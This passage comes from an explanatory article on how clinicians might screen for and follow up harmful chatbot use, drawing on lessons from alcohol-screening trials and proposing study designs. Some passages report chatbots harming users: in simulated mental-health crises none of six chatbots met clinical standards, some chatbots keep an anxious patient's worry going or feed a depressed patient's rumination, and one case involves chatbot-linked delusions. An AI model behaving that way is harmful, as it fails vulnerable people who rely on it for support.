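Even so, Frances considers it "far too early" to add chatbot diagnoses to the manuals. He wants clinicians to ask about chatbots whenever a patient has new or worsening symptoms. He went further in a December 2026 interview with Webb, *Dr. Allen Frances on Mental Health Chatbots and the Future of Therapy* (Webb, 2026), saying that clinicians should always ask how often and when patients use a chatbot, what they discuss, what triggers the use and what results from it.

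Clinicians can ask about chatbot use early and still wait to diagnose, and a screener suits that approach because it doesn't diagnose. But his definition of addiction would be a poor target for a screener. A question that required the pleasure to be gone would miss the man with five virtual lovers, who presumably still enjoyed their company while his sleep and work were suffering.

### What evidence would change their minds?

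The sceptics should find a study convincing if clinicians who hadn't seen any scale scores identified people who couldn't control their chatbot use and had lost something important because of it. The study would also have to show that an existing illness didn't explain the loss. A trial would be more convincing still if it randomly assigned harmed users to cut down or carry on as before, and those who cut down recovered better.

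People who want an early warning should worry less if heavy users, followed for several years, lost no more sleep, friends or skills than similar people who used chatbots little. The survey of Chinese adolescents, in which dependence on AI didn't predict later depression or anxiety, probably wouldn't persuade them because it lasted only half a year. But they need to say in advance how long a study must last, or they could dismiss any reassuring result as too early.

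Frances objects to a diagnosis on practical grounds, so he might accept criteria that identified the few people in serious trouble without diagnosing the many who are fine. Researchers can measure how well a set of criteria does this.

### Safeguards that researchers can test

A clinic can screen for harm without calling it addiction, so it doesn't have to wait for the dispute to end. But the screener will protect ordinary users from being treated as ill only if developers write the questions to do this and check that they work.

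| Safeguard | How to test it |
|---|---|
| **Require functional impairment or danger** | Interview people who screen positive and count those with neither |
| **Never count hours, fondness or daily use alone** | Among people whom clinicians judge well, compare false alarms in light and heavy users |
| **Ask what the use does for the person, but don't score the answer** | See whether scoring it would improve agreement with the interviews |
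| **Separate work, study and disability access from use that displaces life** | Compare false alarms and missed cases in each group |
| **Check whether depression or loneliness explains the answers** | Compare false alarms in people with and without them |
| **Call the result a prompt for conversation** | Randomly vary the label and see whether clinicians act differently |

There is wide agreement that heavy use alone isn't enough to indicate illness. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* repeats the warning that the amount of use can't establish an addiction, and *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) cites the same concern about teenagers' use of technology. In one large gaming study, people who met the proposed criteria for a disorder were no less healthy than other players and mainly played more, according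 to *Internet Gaming Addiction*.

What a person gets from a chatbot is more informative. Vasiliu reports that in the Chinese survey, wanting to escape bad feelings and wanting company helped explain why distressed adolescents later scored higher on AI dependence, while using AI for fun or practical tasks did not. He also describes a study of 364 chatbot users in which addiction scores were associated with emotional attachment but not with attachment to the chatbot's practical usefulness.

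These associations are with scale scores, which are a poor guide to harm. A clinician should therefore use a person's purpose for using a chatbot to understand their answer, not count it towards a positive result. Two women might both talk to a chatbot every night about a quarrel with a sister. One is working out what to say and then phones her sister, while the other has stopped phoning hers.

A screener that exempts chatbot use for work would miss someone caught in the cycle that Yankouskaya and colleagues describe, who works every evening and no longer sees his children. It is better to ask what the chatbot use has displaced, whatever its purpose.

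The same rule helps disabled people. If a man who can't speak clearly after a stroke is able to keep his job and his friends by writing all his messages with a chatbot, the chatbot is adding to his life.

People may miss work and avoid friends because they are depressed or lonely, so a screener could wrongly attribute these problems to chatbot use. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which Danish high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. They may have turned to the chatbots because they were lonely.

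If the question flags 25 of 100 depressed patients whom a chatbot hasn't harmed, but only 5 of 100 similar patients without depression, it is partly measuring depression, and the developers should change the wording. They shouldn't simply adjust the results for depression, because if a chatbot made someone depressed, the adjustment would remove part of the harm the question is meant to find.

The name of the result matters because terms in this field don't have settled meanings. Vasiliu defines problematic use as involving impairment or distress, and dependence as reliance that may involve no clear impairment, yet he ranks dependence as more severe. A patient who reads "dependent" in her records can't tell which meaning her doctor had in mind. The plainer label "Chatbot use: worth discussing" makes no claim about an illness.

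### Replacing "chatbot" with "friend"

Before paying for clinical interviews, screener developers could run a cheap check based on the satirical questionnaire about friends. They would replace "AI chatbot" in their question with "friend", "book" or "search engine", make only the other changes grammar requires, and see who screens positive.

Participants should do all four activities at least weekly, so that every version applies to them. Researchers would randomly give each person only one version, so that nobody notices the swap, and would use the same answer options and cutoff for all versions. With 400 people per version, or 1,600 in all, a 10% positive rate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

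| Question about chatbots | Replacement | What a yes would probably mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Would you feel uncomfortable without one?** | Search engine | The person needs it for work |
| **Do you feel less alone when you talk to one?** | Friend | The friendship is a good one |
| **Have you missed work because you were using one?** | Book | The person lost something, whatever the cause |

The positive rates alone wouldn't show whether the question mistakes ordinary use for illness, because someone who loses a job after too many nights out with friends has also been harmed. Researchers should therefore ask everyone who screens positive to describe briefly what happened, remove the name of the activity, and have clinicians judge whether each description shows a real loss. If most of the people flagged by the friend, book or search engine version had lost nothing, the question probably measures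 enthusiasm or need.

This check can reject useful questions. If the CAGE question about drinking first thing in the morning were about coffee instead of alcohol, it would flag millions of healthy people. The original question is still useful because doctors have separate evidence about what morning drinking indicates. Much less evidence of that kind exists for chatbot use, so developers who want to keep a question that fails the check should have to produce some.

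### A limit on false alarms among heavy users

A screener can have high overall specificity and still wrongly flag many heavy users. If 100 of 1,000 patients without harmful use were heavy chatbot users, a question that flagged half of those 100 and nobody else would have a specificity of 95%.

Before seeing any results, developers should therefore set a maximum false-positive rate for heavy users who are well. Ten per cent is a reasonable starting point, though it is a judgment about how many unnecessary conversations are acceptable.

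To run the check, researchers would recruit the heaviest tenth of users, preferably identified from device logs because people estimate their own use poorly. The group should include people who use chatbots for work, study, company and disability access. A clinician who doesn't know their screening answers would interview them about sleep, work, relationships and safety, and decide whether they are well before hearing anything about chatbots. Otherwise, a clinician who dislikes companion apps might see illness in anyone who uses one.

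The researchers would then count how many of the people judged to be well had screened positive. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%, they would need an observed rate clearly below 10%.

| Heavy users judged well | Most who may screen positive | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 1 | 28% |
| **100** | 4 | 44% |
| **200** | 12 | 80% |

A good question would usually fail in a small study, so a sensible minimum is 200 heavy users who are well. If a fifth of heavy users turned out to be unwell, researchers would have to interview 250 to find that many. They should also report the false-positive rate for each kind of user, since the overall rate could be low even if the rate among disabled participants were high. An estimate based on only 50 disabled participants would be rough, though.

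### What a strict impairment rule would miss

Developers who limit false positives also need to set a minimum sensitivity, because a question that never flagged anyone would meet the limit. Even then, a rule that requires impairment will find some people late.

The software developer who came to believe that her husband was writing the chatbot's replies might have passed every safeguard in the table above in the early months, when the chatbot still soothed her, as Treuer and Incze describe. At that stage, a clinician might reasonably have counted her as a heavy user who was well.

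Screening for early signs, such as a sudden rise in use together with lost sleep and withdrawal from friends, might catch developing psychosis sooner. But many students show the same signs during exam week. If 500 of a clinic's 10,000 patients had these signs and five of the 500 were becoming psychotic, 99% of the flags would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag only led the clinician to ask a few more questions, but it would be indefensible if the flag were recorded as a disorder.

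A better solution is to keep the impairment rule for routine screening but not rely on it when there are other reasons for concern. Frances's advice to ask about chatbots whenever symptoms are new or getting worse would cover many early cases of psychosis, if someone notices the symptoms. Services for first episodes of psychosis could ask every patient.

A strict rule would still miss people who are losing control of their use but haven't yet suffered other harm. A student might delete an app five times, reinstall it each time and keep passing her exams. She would screen negative, although she may badly want help. A clinic could add an unscored question, such as "Would you like to talk about your use of chatbots?", and follow up with anyone who says yes. This wouldn't help patients who see no problem, but the student could get help while she is still passing her exams.

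## What should follow a positive answer, and would asking help patients?

The student who would like to talk about her chatbot use benefits only if somebody then talks to her and the conversation helps. Even an accurate question won't improve patients' health if staff don't act on the answers or have nothing effective to offer. Researchers have studied both problems in alcohol screening.

### What counselling after an alcohol question achieves

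The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is a panel that grades preventive care. Its August 2025 draft recommendation, *Unhealthy Alcohol Use in Adolescents and Adults*, gives a B grade to asking adults about drinking and briefly counselling those who drink too much, meaning the panel is moderately certain of a moderate net benefit.

The grade is based largely on 79 trials of counselling, which was usually a single session of 15 minutes or less. In the 38 trials that the reviewers could pool, counselled patients cut their drinking by 1.6 drinks a week more than the control groups did. Across 17 trials, their odds of exceeding the recommended limits were 35% lower.

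These are worthwhile effects for 15 minutes' work, but the control groups improved too. The median reduction was 3.6 drinks a week with counselling and 2.3 without it. A clinic that only compared its patients before and after counselling would have credited counselling with the whole reduction, most of which would have happened anyway.

The evidence on the consequences of drinking, such as fights or going to work drunk, is weaker. Across 23 trials the differences were small, and they were statistically significant only among young adults. A screener for harmful chatbot use is about consequences, so this may be the more relevant result.

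HealthDay's *USPSTF recommends screening adults for unhealthy alcohol use* (2025) reports that the reviewers found only one randomized trial of screening itself, in pregnant women, and 84 of interventions. The argument for asking everyone is therefore indirect. The questions find risky drinkers and counselling helps them, so asking should help. That is plausible if clinics actually do the counselling.

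USPSTF considers the evidence on alcohol screening and counselling insufficient for 12- to 17-year-olds. In one study of 1,871 young people who had screened positive for alcohol, drugs or depression, 4.8% of those at practices with routine screening and counselling had an alcohol-related diagnosis seven years later, compared with 7.8% of the others. But the researchers didn't measure drinking directly, and three of the four American trials found no significant benefit. Nobody has firmly established that asking teenagers about alcohol helps them, and teenagers are the group many people would like to ask about chatbots first.

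The 2018 recommendation gave the same two grades (MDedge, *USPSTF advises primary care screen unhealthy alcohol use*). The panel, which had eight new members, considered the draft in November 2026 at its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025 (AcademyHealth, 2026, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*).

### Finding patients and then not helping them

*Physician versus non-physician delivery of alcohol screening, brief intervention and referral* (Mertens, Chi and colleagues, 2015) describes ADVISe, a large trial that tested who should ask about alcohol and who should follow up. The researchers randomly assigned 54 clinics in northern California to three groups of 18. In the first group, doctors did both the screening and the follow-up. In the second, medical assistants asked the single alcohol question, and nurses, health educators or behavioural specialists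 counselled the patients who screened positive. The third group carried on as usual.

| | Doctors did everything | Assistants asked, other staff counselled | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average share of patients screened** | 9% | 51% | 3.5% |
| **Patients who screened positive** | 3,108 | 15,581 | 1,132 |
| **Positives who received counselling or a referral** | 1,381 (44%) | 531 (3.4%) | 30 (2.7%) |

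The assistants found five times as many risky drinkers as the doctors did, but fewer than half as many patients got any help as with the doctors. The counsellors were often busy, so patients needed another appointment or a phone call. Clinics were short of rooms, and staff reported that patients didn't want to see somebody new.

All three groups had the same question and automatic reminder in their electronic records. The usual-care clinics still asked almost nobody, so adding a chatbot question to the record probably wouldn't achieve much without training and supervision.

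Mertens and colleagues suggest that assistants should ask the question and doctors should follow up. The trial didn't test this arrangement, though it sounds sensible. The few doctors who asked were probably the most willing to counsel, and they might not have managed a rate of 44% with five times as many patients.

For harmful chatbot use, follow-up could matter more than accuracy. The imaginary screener in the section on cutoffs caught 170 of 200 true cases among 10,000 patients. If staff followed up only 3.4% of positives, about six of those 170 people would get any help, compared with 75 if staff followed up 44%. Raising the screener's sensitivity from 85% to 95% would catch 20 more people, but at the 3.4% follow-up rate, probably at most one of them would get help.

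ADVISe measured what staff did, not how much patients drank afterwards, so it can't show whether the doctors' counselling, which averaged five minutes, worked as well as the other staff's 23 minutes.

### Current advice about chatbots

Professional bodies now tell clinicians to ask about chatbots, and their advice on what to do next is mostly about how to discuss chatbot use with patients. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* recommends four steps adapted from a viewpoint by Saba and Weeks. Sentio, a training institute whose research appears in the article, summarizes the steps as asking every patient, finding out what the chatbot does for them, exploring concerns with their permission, and continuing to return to the subject. One suggested question is, "Have any responses been less helpful or made you feel worse?" Therapists can also invite patients to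 bring in chatbot replies and teach them to write prompts that challenge unhelpful thinking.

In June 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) answered a clinician who asked whether to tell families, especially those with children under 15, to avoid chatbots altogether. The AAP considers this unrealistic because search engines, social media and games now contain chatbots. It wants paediatricians to ask about AI as routinely as they ask about sleep, and parents to try questions such as "Can you show me how it works?" It also advises parents to watch for changes in sleep, withdrawal from other people and mentions of an AI friend, although mentioning an AI friend is a poor warning sign by itself.

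Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (August 2026) wrote a guide for primary care doctors, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*. A companion piece, *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, advises doctors to find out what the patient wants from the chatbot, whether the patient is using it safely, and whether it adds to professional care or replaces it.

Clinicians may need more specific advice than this. Torous's team sent over 100 of them a case like that of the man with OCD who left his support groups. Torous reports that many missed basic questions about the patient's chatbot use. He doesn't say how many missed each one, and a clinician's written reply to a case may differ from what they would do with a patient. His group now suggests asking about five things: the amount and timing of use, the topics, what the patient gets from it, what it has replaced,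 and which chatbot it is. Clinicians can also ask to see a transcript.

### A screener with an action for each result

The *Digital Media Use Screener* (2025), a questionnaire from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, includes instructions for clinicians on what to do with each result. It asks 12- to 17-year-olds 11 questions about screens in general. The first five cover sleep, family, friends, interests and grades. The other six cover screen use, such as when the teenager stops at night and whether they argue with their parents about it. Each question has five answers, from A to E, with D and E the most worrying.

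| Result | Answers | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal concern** | No D or E | Reassure the parents and encourage healthy habits |
| **Potential concern** | At least one D in both parts | Look for contributing factors and discuss strategies |
| **Significant concern** | At least one E in both parts | Check for ADHD, social anxiety, autism and depression, and make sure any such condition is treated |

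Clinicians can repeat the questionnaire after three to six months. If the concerns persist, the Lab's *Clinician's Guide to the Digital Media Use Screener (Beta Version)* suggests referring the patient to a specialist service, such as the hospital's own clinic for problems with interactive media.

The scoring needs work. A teenager who often spends time alone at home and often looks at a phone during homework is rated "potential concern", and many healthy teenagers must fit that description. If both answers are "almost always", the result is "significant concern". Someone with an E in one part and only a D in the other doesn't fit any of the three levels as written.

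The Digital Wellness Lab calls the screener a beta version. It released the screener because clinicians wanted better tools, and it will refine it through research. The lab gives no figures for sensitivity or specificity. The screener's link between results and actions is worth copying for chatbots, but its cutoffs are not.

### From a positive answer to a plan

A case in Nadkarni and colleagues' guide shows what a clinician might do. In its *Clinical Summary*, a 27-year-old woman with generalized anxiety disorder relies on a chatbot for daily support while her anxiety and depressive symptoms worsen. She takes a low dose of the antidepressant citalopram, 10 mg a day. Suppose she answers the draft screening question by saying she has missed three things in the past three months because of a chatbot.

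The clinician should first find out whether the patient is in danger, by asking about suicidal thoughts, nights with hardly any sleep, strange new beliefs and any medication she has stopped. A worrying answer may call for action that day. The clinician also shouldn't assume that the chatbot has already told the patient to get help. Sentio reports that its researchers tested six popular chatbots in simulated mental health crises, and none met clinical standards.

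If the patient is safe, the clinician can ask what happened the last time she missed something and what she was using the chatbot for. If the cause was a work deadline, the clinician can stop there. About nine in ten positive answers in the imaginary clinic would be false alarms, so most patients should need no more questions than these.

If the chatbot seems to be part of the problem, the clinician needs to look for an underlying illness. Anxiety may be leading this woman to use the chatbot, or its reassurance may be keeping her anxiety going. Torous gives similar examples for other conditions, such as a chatbot that keeps a depressed patient going over the same thoughts or one that fails to challenge a patient with an eating disorder. This woman may simply need better treatment for her anxiety.

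The Digital Wellness Lab considers it essential to address such conditions before trying to change a young person's media habits. I think that is too strict for chatbots. A patient who is awake until four every morning needs sleep whatever the diagnosis, and waiting could be dangerous if the clinician suspects mania.

The patient and clinician can then agree on one specific change, such as not using the chatbot after midnight or going back to a support group. APA advises users to limit AI so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. Sometimes the change has little to do with the chatbot. APA's Vaile Wright told Aspen Public Radio (2026) that if a client used a chatbot to avoid difficult conversations with a spouse, she would help the client have those conversations safely.

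Giving up the chatbot completely is often a bad first step, because a patient with no other source of support could be worse off without it. In APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 36% of psychologists reported patients becoming dependent on a chatbot to some degree, and 15% reported patients with distorted thinking or delusions. But among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed or heard that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

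Finally, they should set a date to see whether the change has helped. Three to six months may be fine for a teenager whose grades are slipping, but two to four weeks seems more sensible for an adult who is losing sleep. If the clinician repeats the draft question after a month, its period should change from three months to "since we last met", because three months would still include the two months before the woman's first appointment.

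### Does treatment help?

The evidence for treating harmful chatbot use is thin. Two patients got better after treatment that included changing how they used a chatbot. The software developer who thought her husband was writing the chatbot's replies recovered, and the man with five virtual lovers improved. These cases are encouraging, but nobody can tell which part of the treatment worked, or whether the patients would have got better without it. The control groups in the alcohol trials are a good reason for caution.

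Clinicians have much better evidence for treating depression, anxiety and OCD than for treating harmful chatbot use. If one of these conditions explains most of a patient's trouble, a positive answer about chatbots might help by leading to treatment for it. But a clinic that already screens for depression might have found the same patient without the chatbot question.

Researchers should test the follow-up before they test screening, because it is much cheaper. Suppose 60% of patients with confirmed harm would still have it after six months without special help, and the pathway reduced this to 40%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need

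(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 94 patients.

About 240 patients would be enough for two groups, allowing for a fifth to drop out. If the pathway didn't help people who clearly had a problem, there would be little reason to search for more of them.

### Harms of asking

A screening question could harm patients even though it carries no physical risk. The USPSTF lists stigma, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the relationship with the clinician as possible harms of alcohol screening, but it found no studies that had examined them. These harms may be rare, or researchers may not have looked for them.

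Medical records are a particular worry with chatbots because a patient's answer can reveal something embarrassing that has little to do with health. The AAP cites a finding that 8% of teenagers have used companion chatbots for romantic or flirtatious conversations. If a paediatrician records such use and a parent can open the record online, the parent may read about it before the teenager gets home. An adult might worry that an insurer will see "AI dependence" in the record and treat it as a diagnosis.

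Clinicians can reduce these risks by telling patients which people may see their answer and by recording only what matters for care. A note such as "Missed two shifts after using a chatbot at night, agreed to stop at midnight" is more useful than "AI dependence" and less likely to mislead.

Screening also takes time. The doctors in ADVISe said the single alcohol question took less than a minute. At a minute each, asking 10,000 patients about chatbots would take about 167 hours. Following up with the 1,640 who screened positive would add 137 hours at five minutes each, or 629 hours at 23 minutes each. Even with the shorter follow-up, if one in five of the 170 true cases got better as a result, the clinic would have spent about nine hours per patient helped.

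Nine hours might be well spent on a patient who had stopped taking lithium, but staff could use the same time to ask about alcohol, where the evidence of benefit is much stronger. If a clinic asks as few patients about drinking as the usual-care clinics in ADVISe did, it should probably fix that before adding a question about chatbots.

### A trial of screening

To find out whether screening helps, researchers could randomly assign clinics to three groups. Patients in every clinic would answer the same screener on a confidential research form, and researchers would interview everyone who screened positive to identify the true cases.

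| Group | What clinicians would get |
|---|---|
| **Usual care** | Nothing new |
| **Conversation** | Training in how to ask about AI, without patients' screening results |
| **Screening** | The same training, the screening results and the follow-up pathway |

Comparing the last two groups would show whether a fixed question adds anything to the conversation that Saba and Weeks recommend. Patients in immediate danger would get help in every group. The research interviews might lead some patients in the usual-care group to change their habits, which would make screening look less useful than it is.

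The main outcome should be whether an interviewer who doesn't know the patient's group still finds harm after six months. Researchers should also record sleep, missed work, contact with friends and psychiatric admissions. Hours of chatbot use would be a poor main outcome, because a patient could use a chatbot less and be no better. Researchers should follow the people wrongly flagged too, to see whether the extra attention made them anxious, less open with their doctor or less likely to come back.

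Under the same assumptions, the trial might need about 140 true cases per group instead of 94, to allow for dropouts and for similarities between patients at the same clinic. At the imaginary clinic's rates, finding them would take about 8,200 patients per group and some 4,000 interviews in all. Each group in ADVISe saw around 200,000 patients in a year, so a large health system could supply enough patients, though the interviews would be expensive. If the pathway reduced lasting harm only from 60% to 50%, the trial would have to be about four times as large.

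Staff who move between clinics could spoil the comparison. In ADVISe, some assistants covered for absent colleagues at clinics in the other groups and asked the alcohol question there. Randomizing whole medical centres would prevent most of this, but the trial would then need more patients.

The trial would probably take about two and a half years. The assistants in ADVISe went from screening 38% of patients in the first month to screening 60% by the end of the year, so staff should have six months to practise before recruitment starts. Recruitment might take another year, and researchers should follow each patient for 12 months, since a change that lasts six months may not last a year.
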